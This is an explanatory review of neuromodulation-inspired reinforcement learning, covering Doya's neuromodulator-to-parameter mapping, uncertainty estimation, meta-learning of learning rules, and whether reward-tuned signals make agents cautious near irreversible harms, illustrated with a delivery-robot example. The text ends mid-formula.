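# Neuromodulation-inspired learning signals and cautious exploration in reinforcement learning agents

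## What is the proposal, and what do its terms mean?

Neuromodulation-inspired reinforcement learning is an approach to building artificial agents that adjust how they learn while they are running. It is based on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that spread widely through the brain and change how neurons respond and learn. In most artificial agents, learning is controlled by a few numbers that an engineer chose in advance, such as how far one surprising result should move an estimate. The proposal is to let signals inside the agent set those numbers, as neuromodulators may do in animals. Some researchers name the signals after emotions, such as fear, curiosity or self-doubt. Some also hope the signals will make agents safer by helping them cope when their surroundings change and hold back from actions they cannot undo.

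### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent receives an observation of that state and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A good policy collects a large total of reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

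V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here V(s) is the value of state s. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now.

The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and corrects the estimate each time the agent takes that action. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the correction as:

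Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term with "max" is the value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, often written δ. It is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the agent expected. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves.

For example, a delivery robot at a junction might value a left turn at 3 and a right turn at 2. It turns right, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a corridor whose best action it values at 4. With γ = 0.9, the outcome is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the prediction error is 2.6. With α = 0.1, the value of turning right rises to 2.26, and the robot still ranks left higher. With α = 0.5, it rises to 3.3, and the robot ranks right higher after a single trip. For a more short-sighted robot, with γ = 0.5 and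 α = 0.1, the error would be only 1 and the value would rise to 2.1.

Estimates alone do not settle what to do, because an agent that always takes the best-looking action never finds out about the others. The softmax rule makes the choice partly random:

P(a) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b

The inverse temperature β (beta) sets how strongly the robot's choices depend on estimated value. At β = 0, it picks either option with equal probability. With the values at 3 and 2.26, it turns right about 32 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 2 per cent of the time at β = 5.

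The learning rate (α), the inverse temperature (β) and the discount factor (γ) are metaparameters, numbers that govern how an agent learns. Setting each one involves a trade-off, and *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, course notes from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), gives rules of thumb. To average over about N past experiences, an agent needs an α near 1/N, so a rate of 0.1 covers roughly the last ten experiences and a rate near one covers almost none but the latest. To plan for a goal n steps away, it needs a γ of about 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. Moving γ still closer to one makes prediction harder and learning slower. The usual practice is to start β low and raise it as the agent's estimates improve.

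### Doya's mapping

Those rules of thumb help only someone who already knows the task. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya observed that most learning robots worked only in laboratories, because a human expert had to tune their settings by trial and error, whereas even primitive animals adjust to unpredicted environments without help. Doya inferred that brains must have some mechanism for metalearning, which means adjusting the settings that control learning, and proposed the neuromodulators as the candidate.

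The anatomy makes this a reasonable guess. Small clusters of cells, many of them in the brain stem, make these chemicals and send fibres across the cerebral cortex and other regions. The chemicals' effects can last a long time and depend on the receptor. Such a system looks suited to broadcasting a setting rather than carrying detailed messages. Doya's 2002 paper, *Metalearning and Neuromodulation*, sets out the theory at length, and most later work starts from its four pairings.

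| Neuromodulator | Main sources in the brain | Quantity in the model | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Ventral tegmental area, substantia nigra | Prediction error (δ) | The estimate moves up |
| Acetylcholine | Septum, Meynert nucleus, pedunculopontine nucleus | Learning rate (α) | New outcomes count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Locus coeruleus | Inverse temperature (β) | Choice follows estimated value more closely |
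| Serotonin | Raphe nuclei | Discount factor (γ) | Later rewards count for more |

Dopamine differs from the other three rows because it corresponds to the prediction error, which is what the agent learns from, rather than to a metaparameter. Every Q-learning agent already computes this error, so for an engineer the new part of the proposal is the other three rows. Copying them requires a metalearning signal, which is an internal quantity that adjusts one or more metaparameters while the agent runs.

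The mapping may not describe real brains accurately. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) build on it in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* but call it potentially too simple. The evidence is strongest for dopamine and least settled for serotonin. An engineer can ignore some of this uncertainty, since a rule for setting α may work in software whatever acetylcholine does in the brain. But then the brain no longer counts as evidence that the rule works, and experiments have to show that it does.

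Emotion was part of the theory from the start. Doya wrote in 1999 that neuroscientists had mostly studied emotions as emergency programmes, such as fleeing and freezing. Doya suggested treating emotion as the metalearning system itself, and pointed to mood disorders as cases in which learning runs out of control. Researchers who build agents use the word more loosely. In the 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning agents that Moerland and colleagues surveyed, "emotion" means a quantity derived from such things as the agent's values, its needs or its model of the world. This report uses "affect-like signal" for an internal quantity that plays some of the roles of an emotion, without claiming that anything is felt. Such a signal need not change a metaparameter. A "fear" term, for example, may simply subtract from the reward or veto an action. Moerland and colleagues think the work could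 benefit researchers who want faster learning, those who want robots that people can understand and warm to, and those who want to test theories of emotion. They do not list safety as a main reason for the work.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is the usual candidate for what a metalearning signal responds to. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes, so collecting more data does not reduce it. After a thousand throws of a fair die, the next throw is as unpredictable as the first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can remedy. For example, someone who suspects that a die is loaded can find out by throwing it repeatedly.

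Agents commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. The models give similar answers where data are plentiful, but their answers diverge where data are scarce, because each answer then depends on that model's starting point or sample. Suppose five models value one action at 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0, and another at 9, 1, 5, −2 and 7. Both actions average 4, so an agent that looks only at averages cannot tell them apart, but the variance across the models is 0.004 for the first action and 16 for the second.

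Lee and colleagues give a fuller definition for models that predict a whole spread of possible returns (a return is the discounted total of future reward) instead of one average. Each model θ reports a series of quantiles y₁, y₂, … of that spread, and then

epistemic uncertainty = average over i of [ variance of yᵢ across models ]

aleatoric uncertainty = variance over i of [ average of yᵢ across models ]

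The first line measures how much the models disagree about each quantile. The second measures the spread that remains after averaging their estimates. In a simpler experiment, where the agent only chooses among options with unknown payouts, Lee and colleagues use the variance of the ensemble's mean estimates as the epistemic part and a running average of squared prediction errors as the aleatoric part.

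That running average measures noise reliably only while the payouts are stable. If they suddenly change, the errors grow, and the formula records the change as noise. The problem is general because a large prediction error has at least two possible causes: the observations may be noisy around a fixed quantity (stochasticity), or the quantity itself may be changing (volatility). *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes the standard view that learning rates should be low in noisy but static settings and high in volatile ones.

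Lee and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as the counterpart of what neuroscientists call unexpected uncertainty, the extra variability that appears when the context changes, as when a shift in climate brings London temperatures that a seasonal forecast cannot account for. The two match only loosely, because an ensemble's predictions can keep agreeing after the context has changed. If five models learned from last year's London temperatures, their predictions for London will agree until this year's readings arrive. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore decent evidence that epistemic uncertainty is high, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is low.

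### What can change, and what cannot be undone

"Distribution shift" means a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it now faces. The phrase covers a lot, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it up by splitting a single step of the loop into its parts:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

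The letters stand for state, observation, action, next state and reward, and each factor can change independently of the others. The delivery robot may start its rounds from a new depot (an initial-state shift), get a scratch on its camera (observation), run on a chip that rounds numbers more coarsely (policy implementation) or encounter a wet floor (transition), or its owner may start rewarding different deliveries (reward). Any of these changes may happen between training and use, during operation, or both.

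Under this definition, a shift is a change in the process that generates the agent's experience. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, there is no shift, however much the scene varies. Changing the rule so that they move two cells per step is a shift. An agent does not cause a shift when it visits new places because of what it has learned.

One of their examples poses a problem for any signal that depends on what the agent observes. An agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Then the probability of starting on the left drops to 0.3, and at the same time the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70 per cent of the time at the start, so it can discover the change only by moving. If the first move is the dangerous one, an alarm based on observations will go off too late.

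Wibowo and colleagues also tested three common algorithms in small grid worlds and compared published benchmark results. The ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, and no method ranked first in every case. None of the earlier studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in observation or policy implementation. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that some signal makes agents "robust to distribution shift" unless they know which shift is meant.

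An irreversible state, or trap, is one from which the agent cannot return to its earlier options. For the robot, the bottom of a staircase is a trap. Traps can exist without shifts, as with a staircase in a building that never changes, and many shifts do no lasting harm. The worst case is a shift near a trap, such as when the floor is wet for the first time and the robot is next to the stairs.

### Adapting fast, learning stably, acting cautiously

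We might want three different things from the robot on that wet floor. Adapting fast means relearning its braking distance within a few skids. Learning stably means not discarding everything it knows about dry floors because of one puddle. Acting cautiously means slowing down near the stairs before the first skid. A robot can do well on the first two and still fall down the stairs, because both concern how it learns from skids that have already happened. Conversely, a robot that never leaves its charging dock is cautious but learns nothing.

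Doya's theory was about adapting fast and learning stably. Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, presents the choice of learning rate as a balance between how fast to learn from new experience and how stably to keep old knowledge. Aversion to risk appears in the same review, but in another part of the model. There the value of a prospect is a product of three functions:

V = f(amount) × g(delay) × h(probability)

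The discount factor is part of g, while risk aversion comes from curvature in f or h. A common form of h is h(p) = p / (p + H(1 − p)), where H = 1 leaves probabilities unchanged and a larger H gives uncertain outcomes less weight. At H = 10, a 90 per cent chance is weighted as about 47 per cent. Doya also mentions min-max evaluation, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad and can explain why people buy insurance. The learning rate and the inverse temperature play no part in discounting or risk aversion.

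Under uncertainty, the theory can favor less cautious behavior. On Doya's account, a decision maker who suspects that the environment has changed should explore more and learn faster. In the softmax rule, more exploration means a lower β. Suppose the robot has a third option at the junction, driving down the stairs, and has correctly learned to value it at −5, against 3 for left and 2.26 for right. At β = 1 it takes the stairs about once in 4,400 choices. At β = 0.2 it takes them about once in ten, because a lower β reduces the influence of the learned values on its choices. An agent can instead explore only the options it has reason to think harmless, but something other than β has to rule out the rest.

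The way adaptation is measured can blur the same distinction. Wibowo and colleagues combine performance before and after a shift with the time and extent of recovery into one score, and report the immediate damage separately. The combined score is informative for an agent that can recover, but an agent that has fallen into a trap has no recovery time to measure, so the immediate damage is the relevant figure.

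### Why look to brains for caution?

If Doya's theory was not about caution, the idea that brains can teach it needs support from elsewhere. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make the most developed case. Their starting point is that animals explore and exploit their surroundings while keeping themselves alive, and that humans, the only agents known to have general intelligence, explore safely and cope with conditions far from their earlier experience. They attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, which researchers can study and perhaps copy. They list safe exploration of unknown environments under robustness, one of three branches into which they divide technical safety work. (The other two are specifying what the system should do and checking that it does it.)

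Their clearest argument about irreversible harm uses the familiar thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and takes the world apart for material. They argue that an agent built for safe exploration would hold back even if it misunderstood the order, because changing the world so drastically and irreversibly is dangerous in itself. An agent with homeostatic drives, which weaken as they are satisfied, like hunger, would get less reward from each further paperclip and would probably stop.

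The premise somewhat overstates the brain's role in keeping humans safe. A good deal of human safety comes from handrails, parents and other people's warnings, which an agent with a human-like brain would not automatically have. Mineault and colleagues also acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and that a direct copy of the brain would reproduce these tendencies. They recommend selecting particular useful properties instead.

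They also doubt that anyone can yet infer the relevant properties from brain data. The obvious approach is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which one best predicts neural recordings. On a well-known vision benchmark, scores have barely moved in six years. In language, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted the brain responses of English speakers equally well, although the speakers were not translating from German. If such different objectives predict brain responses equally well, the comparison cannot show which objective the brain has. Human reward functions probably also have many components, depend on context and change over a lifetime. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, works only on small problems and under assumptions that probably fail, and data on inborn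 rewards are scarce outside a few cases such as songbirds and fruit flies.

The paperclip argument also concerns the brain's reward and loss functions, which define what it is trying to achieve, while Doya's neuromodulator proposal concerns how quickly it learns, how randomly it acts and how far ahead it looks. An agent could match an animal on all three of these settings and still be rewarded only for making paperclips.

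More recent advocates divide the work in a similar way. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a research plan that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists brittle learning among the three main weaknesses of current AI and proposes neuromodulatory control as part of the remedy. Its near-term goals include benchmarks that test whether a learner degrades gracefully under distribution shift. For protection from harm, however, it looks mainly to a different biological mechanism, fast reflexes like those that pull a hand away from pain. In a robot, these would become hard limits with formal guarantees, underneath whatever the upper layers learn.

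## How can an agent set its own learning parameters?

Doya's mapping pairs each neuromodulator with a quantity, but it leaves open how an agent would find good values for its learning rate, inverse temperature and discount factor. Most methods engineers have tried use two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns its task, for example by Q-learning. In the outer loop, a second process checks how well the agent does under its current settings and adjusts them. The outer loop needs its own measure of success, called the outer objective, which is reward in nearly all of this work.

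### Trying changes and keeping those that pay

The simplest outer loop works by trial and error. Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, add a little random noise to a metaparameter and compare two running averages of reward, one over the medium term and one over the long term. If the medium-term average is higher, things have been going better than usual, and the metaparameter's baseline moves in the direction of the noise. If it is lower, the baseline moves the other way. In outline:

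baseline ← baseline + μ × (medium-term average − long-term average) × noise

Suppose the delivery robot's inverse temperature has a baseline of 2, and the current noise of +0.3 raises the inverse temperature to 2.3. Over the next few trips, the medium-term average is 1.2 and the long-term average is 1.0. With μ = 1, the baseline rises by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the medium-term average had been 0.9, the baseline would have fallen by 0.03.

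Schweighofer and Doya tested the rule on a control task and on a simulated decision task in which each button press determined both the immediate reward and the next picture. They report that it found suitable values in both static and changing environments. The rule needs little computation, and they suggest that the fast and slow components of dopamine firing could carry the signal it requires. However, it has its own settings, two for the averages and three for each metaparameter. An engineer who uses it to avoid choosing α, β and γ could therefore have to choose eleven numbers instead of three, although these will hopefully need less careful tuning.

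The rule also attributes changes in reward to β that β did not cause. If someone mops up a wet floor while β happens to be high, the rule treats the resulting rise in reward as an effect of high β. Such coincidences cancel out over many draws because the noise is independent of the mopping, but the building may have changed again by then. A more basic safety problem is that the agent must use a bad setting to find out that it is bad. If a robot falls down the stairs while β is low, it may be too damaged to make the later trips needed to correct β.

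Animals may do something similar. Cinotti, Coutureau and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long-term changes in rat behaviour*, followed 24 rats over 24 days as they learned to choose among three levers. In the easier blocks of trials, the best lever gave a reward 87.5 per cent of the time and the other two 6.25 per cent. The best lever changed with every block, and at the start of a block the rats chose the new one on only 26 to 29 per cent of trials, below the 33 per cent expected by chance, presumably because they were still pressing levers they had preferred earlier. Models in which the average reward rate controlled a metaparameter, either the learning rate or the inverse temperature, reproduced how the rats' behaviour changed over the weeks. Since both versions did so, the behaviour alone does not show which one a rat adjusts.

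Doya's group also used a genetic algorithm to choose fixed metaparameters for simulated foragers, and found that the best settings depended strongly on the task and surroundings (Eriksson, Capi and Doya, 2003, *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*). *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) instead lets the values change during learning. Each learner maximises discounted reward, but learners are selected to continue according to the task's overall goal. This separation matters for safety because the selection criterion does not have to be reward.

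### Calculating the effect of a setting

If the learning rule is a differentiable formula, an agent does not have to wait for lucky noise. Calculus shows how a slightly different setting would have changed the last update. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, use this to adjust the discount factor γ and a second parameter, λ, which sets how far the agent relies on rewards it actually received rather than on its own value estimates. Write θ for the weights of the agent's network, η for the settings being tuned, and E and E′ for two successive batches of experience. Then the two levels are:

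inner: θ′ = θ + f(E, θ, η)

outer: η ← η + κ × [∂J(E′, θ′) / ∂θ′] × [dθ′ / dη]

The inner line is ordinary learning, with f as the update rule. In the outer line, J measures how well the updated agent does on the second batch, and κ sets the size of the adjustment. The first bracket is how performance changes with the weights, and the second is how the updated weights change with η. For example, suppose a slightly higher γ would have shifted the robot's last update towards the right-hand corridor, and right turns then do well in the next batch. A higher γ would have improved performance, so the outer update raises γ.

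Xu and colleagues compute J with a fixed reference discount factor. If J used the γ that the agent is adjusting, the agent would be changing the measure of its performance along with its behaviour. In a small test, they used a chain of ten states in which odd-numbered states gave a steady reward of 0.1 and even-numbered ones gave random noise averaging zero. With a separate γ for each state, the method learned a high γ in the steady states and a low γ in the noisy ones, which stopped the noise from obscuring the small rewards.

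Their main test used 57 Atari video games, scored so that 100 per cent matches a human player. With a hand-tuned discount factor of 0.995, the ordinary agent reached a median of 211.9 per cent. Letting the agent adjust γ raised this to 267.9 per cent, and letting it adjust λ as well raised it to 292.9 per cent. However, the same method with a reference discount of 0.99 reached only 221.6 per cent, so an engineer still had to choose a good value for the reference discount instead of for γ itself.

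Changing γ during learning also makes the agent's value estimates out of date, because they were correct for the old γ. Xu and colleagues solved this by giving the network the current γ as an extra input. Without that input, adjusting γ produced a median score of 183 per cent, worse than keeping γ fixed. A signal that changes what an agent values can do harm if the rest of the agent does not take the change into account.

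The outer loop in these runs also had a short horizon. It adjusted γ based only on how γ affected the latest update, and evaluated that update on stretches of 20 steps plus the agent's own estimate of later rewards. A disaster hundreds of steps later could influence γ only if the agent's estimates already reflected it.

### A second network that modulates the first

Neuromodulators also change how individual neurons respond, and some researchers copy this more directly. Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, use two networks. The main network sees the current state and chooses the action. The modulating network reads the record of earlier states, actions and rewards, and produces a signal z that goes to every neuron in the main network. A neuron with input x then has the output

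σ( z · (x w + b) )

where σ is the neuron's usual response curve and w and b are learned weights. The signal thus sets the slope and offset of each response. At a slope near zero the neuron stops responding to its input, and at a negative slope its response is reversed.

Both networks train together on a large family of tasks, with a new task in every episode. In the simplest family, the agent has to hit a target on a line but sees its position shifted by an unknown amount between −10 and 10. A hit earns 10 points, and a miss loses points equal to the distance to the target. Early in an episode the signal hardly depends on the shift, since the agent has had no chance to work it out. After some misses, the signal settles on a value specific to that shift. After 20,000 training episodes, the agents averaged 4,534 points per episode over 15 training runs, about 97 per cent of the 4,679 expected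 from a perfect statistical reasoner.

This is a metalearning signal only in a loose sense, because it does not set α, β or γ. After training the weights stay fixed, so there is no learning rate left to adjust, and all further adaptation happens through z and the memory behind it. This makes adaptation fast, but the agent can recognise only the sort of variation its training tasks contained.

*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues, 2021) adds modulating neurons inside each layer of a policy network. These neurons multiply the layer's activity by numbers between −1 and 1, so they can weaken, silence or reverse it. The modulated networks did about as well as ordinary ones on simple problems, such as moving to a point on a plane, and their advantage grew as the tasks became harder and less alike. Each comparison used only three random seeds,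 so the pattern across tasks is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

In a third family of tasks in Vecoven and colleagues' paper, the agent sees two targets, one with a reward of 100 and the other with a penalty of 50, and can find out which is which only by touching one. After touching one at random, which earns 25 on average, the agent knows where to go for the rest of the episode. Training therefore favours touching first and learning from the result, which would be the wrong habit if the bad target were a staircase the agent could fall down.

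### Modelling the brain's own circuit

The methods so far borrow an idea from the brain without modelling its anatomy. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* (Silvetti, Vassena and colleagues, 2018) models a particular circuit, which links part of the frontal cortex to two brainstem nuclei, one that releases dopamine and one that releases noradrenaline. The model, called the Reinforcement Meta Learner, has one cortical module that chooses actions and another that chooses how strongly to stimulate the brainstem. Both learn by reinforcement, and the second weighs the extra reward against a penalty for releasing the chemicals. The dopamine nucleus scales the reward signals, and the noradrenaline nucleus sets how much effort the model exerts and adjusts the learning rate.

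The noradrenaline module sets the learning rate, a role that Doya's mapping gives to acetylcholine. It uses the cortex's reward predictions and prediction errors to estimate whether the environment is changing or merely noisy. Silvetti and colleagues designed this estimator by hand.

They tested the model on 432 choices between two options, divided equally among three conditions. In one, the options gave a reward 70 and 30 per cent of the time; in another, both did so 60 per cent of the time; and in the third, the reward probabilities switched unpredictably. Across 12 simulated subjects, the learning rate was higher when the probabilities switched than in either stable condition (t = 5.54 and 5.76, both p < 0.0001), and it did not differ reliably between the two stable conditions (p = 0.13). Earlier experiments had found the same pattern in people. The model chose the better option 66.5 per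 cent of the time in the 70/30 condition and 63.6 per cent of the time when the probabilities switched, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. The model therefore adjusts its learning rate in the right direction, but this task provides only weak evidence that the adjustment leads to very good choices.

The model's strength is that Silvetti and colleagues used a single set of parameters for all their simulations, which also covered effort, working memory and learning without immediate reward. As a design for a safe agent, it has a gap because it penalizes only acting and releasing neuromodulators, with no separate term for damage.

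### Learning the whole rule

More recent work uses the outer loop to design the entire learning rule rather than tune a few of its settings. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) start with a randomly initialised neural network that takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. Many agents train with this network in different environments, and meta-gradients adjust it so that the agents earn more reward. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including environments not used to discover it, and it improved as the set of training environments grew.

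Agents that use DiscoRL also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Some of these predictions tracked upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's choices were about to become. That randomness is close to what β controls, so something like a metalearning signal can emerge without a designer copying it from the brain. One would also expect large rewards and well-timed randomness to matter in a search for rules that score well.

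Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that the version of DiscoRL trained on 103 environments took 2,048 specialised processors 60 hours. To use less computation, Gaspard applied the DiscoRL procedure to sixteen small games generated by random neural networks. Agents trained with the resulting rule beat agents trained with the untrained rule on all 26 games tested. They scored lower than a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm from the 2010s, on most of the games, including all six designed by people. Results also varied between runs. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored 271 to 284, close to the deep Q-network's average of 297, but the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule's average of 150.

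*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of searching for learning rules: evolution, meta-gradients, copying one learned rule into another network, and asking a language model to propose rules as code. The language model found good rules after few trials, but only when it started from a good existing one. Goldie and colleagues also tried to translate learned rules into readable formulas so that people could check how they behave, but this worked poorly for rules with memory or many inputs. A learned optimiser called OPEN is among the hardest of these rules to inspect. It has twelve inputs, including how long training has lasted and how inactive a neuron has become, and is also among the rules most similar to a neuromodulatory system.

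A learned rule may also be used in conditions that its training did not include. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines DiscoRL and OPEN when a partner is learning at the same time, so that each agent's update changes the environment for the other. Such rules do not account for how the partner will respond, because they were trained with a single learner.

Researchers have shown that a machine can discover a competitive general-purpose learning rule, given a great deal of computing power. Practical use is narrower. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes applications to fairly limited robot tasks, such as handling objects and walking. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that deployed AI models learn "essentially nothing" from experience. This is more true of the models' weights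 than of their behaviour, because language models adapt to what is in their prompts, an ability that OIST's notes discuss alongside meta-reinforcement learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose internal control signals that would switch a system between learning by watching and learning by acting.

### Why caution depends on the outer objective

| Method | What the signal depends on | What it adjusts | When it adjusts | Outer objective |
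|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweighofer and Doya | Two reward averages and recent noise | α, β and γ | Gradually, as the averages move | Average reward |
| Xu and colleagues | Effect of the last update on later returns | γ and λ | At every update | Return at a fixed reference discount |
| Vecoven and colleagues | Earlier states, actions and rewards | Slope and offset of neurons | At every step, using weights trained over thousands of episodes | Reward across training tasks |
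| Silvetti and colleagues | Reward predictions and prediction errors | Learning rate, reward signals, effort | From trial to trial | Reward minus the costs of acting and of neuromodulator release |
| Oh and colleagues | The agent's predictions and rewards | The whole update | At every update, using a rule fixed after discovery | Reward across training environments |

Every objective in the last column is a form of reward. A signal tuned for reward makes an agent, such as the delivery robot, careful only where carelessness reduced its reward during training.

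Suppose the robot works in a different building each day and makes ten trips there. Each building has a signposted route, which gives a reward of 1 per trip, and an unmarked route, which the robot provisionally values at 0. An outer loop tunes only the inverse temperature β that the robot uses on its first trip in each new building. On later trips, the robot takes the better of the routes it knows. If it never tries the unmarked route, its total reward is 10 a day.

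In the first training set, the unmarked route is a shortcut worth 2 per trip in half of the buildings and a dead end worth nothing in the other half. Trying it on the first trip leads to a total of 20 in the first case and 9 in the second, which averages 14.5. In the second training set, one building in ten has a staircase on the unmarked route, and a fall costs 100 and ends the day. The other buildings divide evenly between shortcuts and dead ends. Trying the route now averages 0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × 9 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.05. If p is the probability that the robot tries it, the expected reward for a day is

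without staircases: 10 + 4.5p

with staircases: 10 − 6.95p

Under the softmax rule, the robot tries the unmarked route with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(β)). The first training set lowers β to 0, so the robot tries the route half the time. The second raises β to the highest value the engineer allows. If that value is 5, the robot tries the route about 0.7 per cent of the time. The two robots have the same design and outer loop, but they respond very differently to an unfamiliar building. If both then work where one building in ten has such a staircase, the first falls in about one building in 20 and the second in about one in 1,500.

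Caution is worthwhile only when the penalty for a fall exceeds 30.5, so including staircases in the training set would not have been enough by itself. If a fall ended the day but carried no further penalty, trying the unmarked route would average 13.05, and the outer loop would still lower β. This matters for agents trained in simulators, where a crash often only ends the episode and the next one starts with an undamaged robot.

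A large penalty for an accident does not help either if the accident never happens in training. Suppose only one building in 10,000 has the staircase, and the penalty for a fall is one million. The expected penalty for trying the route is then 100, far more than the robot can gain from it. But a robot that trains in 5,000 buildings with β = 0 tries the route about 2,500 times and has a 78 per cent chance of never falling. If it never falls, the outer loop gets the same experience as in the first training set.

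The second robot's caution is narrow, too. It applies only to the first trip in an unfamiliar building, because that was where the danger was, so a wet floor on a familiar route would not trigger it. The caution also lowers the robot's earnings in buildings without staircases, where it earns about 10.0 a day compared with the first robot's 12.25.

Animals may owe some of their caution to evolution, which removes those that die before reproducing. Dupoux and colleagues propose an evolution-inspired outer loop for training their control signals. This loop would produce similar caution only if the simulation also penalized fatal mistakes, and even then mainly toward the dangers it included.

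One remedy is to change the outer objective, J, which need not be reward alone in the two-level formula. Elfwing and colleagues had already separated the criterion for selecting learners from the reward they learn from. An engineer could use harm as the criterion, as work on safe meta-reinforcement learning does, though the outer loop would still need examples of harm or a model of it.

Another approach is to write the sensitivity to bad outcomes into the learning rule by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, Chalmers and Luczak (2022) multiply each prediction error by the agent's probability of choosing that action. If a favourite action turns out badly, its value drops sharply, while an unlikely action needs several good results before it becomes a favourite. This rule earned more than ordinary Q-learning in a choice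 among seven options whose odds changed every 100 steps, but it did worse when there were many options.

The same multiplication can make the robot less safe. If the robot takes the stairs with probability 0.01 and the prediction error is −100, the rule shrinks the error to −1. The robot therefore learns least from accidents that follow its rarest choices.

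## Should surprise make an agent learn faster or slower?

A surprising result should change an agent's estimates a lot if the world has changed, and only a little if the result was a fluke. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy readings, expresses this as a formula. Suppose the agent knows how much the quantity tends to move and how noisy the readings are, and both follow bell curves. Then the learning rate that gives the most accurate estimates is

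α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the variance of the agent's estimate after the last reading, v is the volatility (the variance of the quantity's real change since then), and s is the stochasticity (the variance of the noise in each reading).

Suppose the delivery robot estimates its braking distance at 50 cm but measures 54 cm, so the prediction error is 4 cm. With w = v = 1 and s = 2, α is 0.5, and the estimate rises to 52 cm. With s = 8, α is 0.2, and the same error raises the estimate only to 50.8 cm. If volatility (v) then rises to 7 while w and s stay the same, α returns to 0.5.

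After each reading, w changes to (1 − α)(w + v). In the first case w stays at 1, so the robot's learning rate α stays at 0.5. If the braking distance never changed (v = 0), w would shrink with every reading, and α would be 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/5, as in an ordinary average.

The formula for α does not include the prediction error, so when v and s are known, a surprise changes the estimate but not the learning rate. Surprise affects the learning rate only because a real agent must infer v and s from its prediction errors.

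### Telling change from noise

Volatility and stochasticity are hard to tell apart because both make readings jump around. Suppose one floor has volatility v = 1 and stochasticity s = 2, and another has v = 4 and s = 0.5. Consecutive readings differ by the real change, plus the new reading's noise, minus the old reading's noise. The variance of this difference is v + 2s, which is 5 on both floors. Yet the best long-run learning rate is 0.5 on the first floor and about 0.9 on the second.

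The order of the readings distinguishes the two floors. On the first, the reading after an unusually long stop tends to be shorter because noise does not carry over, while on the second the next stop tends to be long as well. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses this difference to estimate both quantities at once. The model in practice keeps about a hundred guesses for v and s, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to guesses that predict the next outcome well. In simulations with two levels of volatility and two of stochasticity, the model recovered both, and its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity.

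This method needs at least one more reading after the surprise. The robot gets that reading by braking again on the same floor, which is risky at the top of a staircase.

A single reading can be enough if the world changes in sudden jumps. Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar (2025), in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, describe a model for this case, in which

α = ω + τ − ωτ

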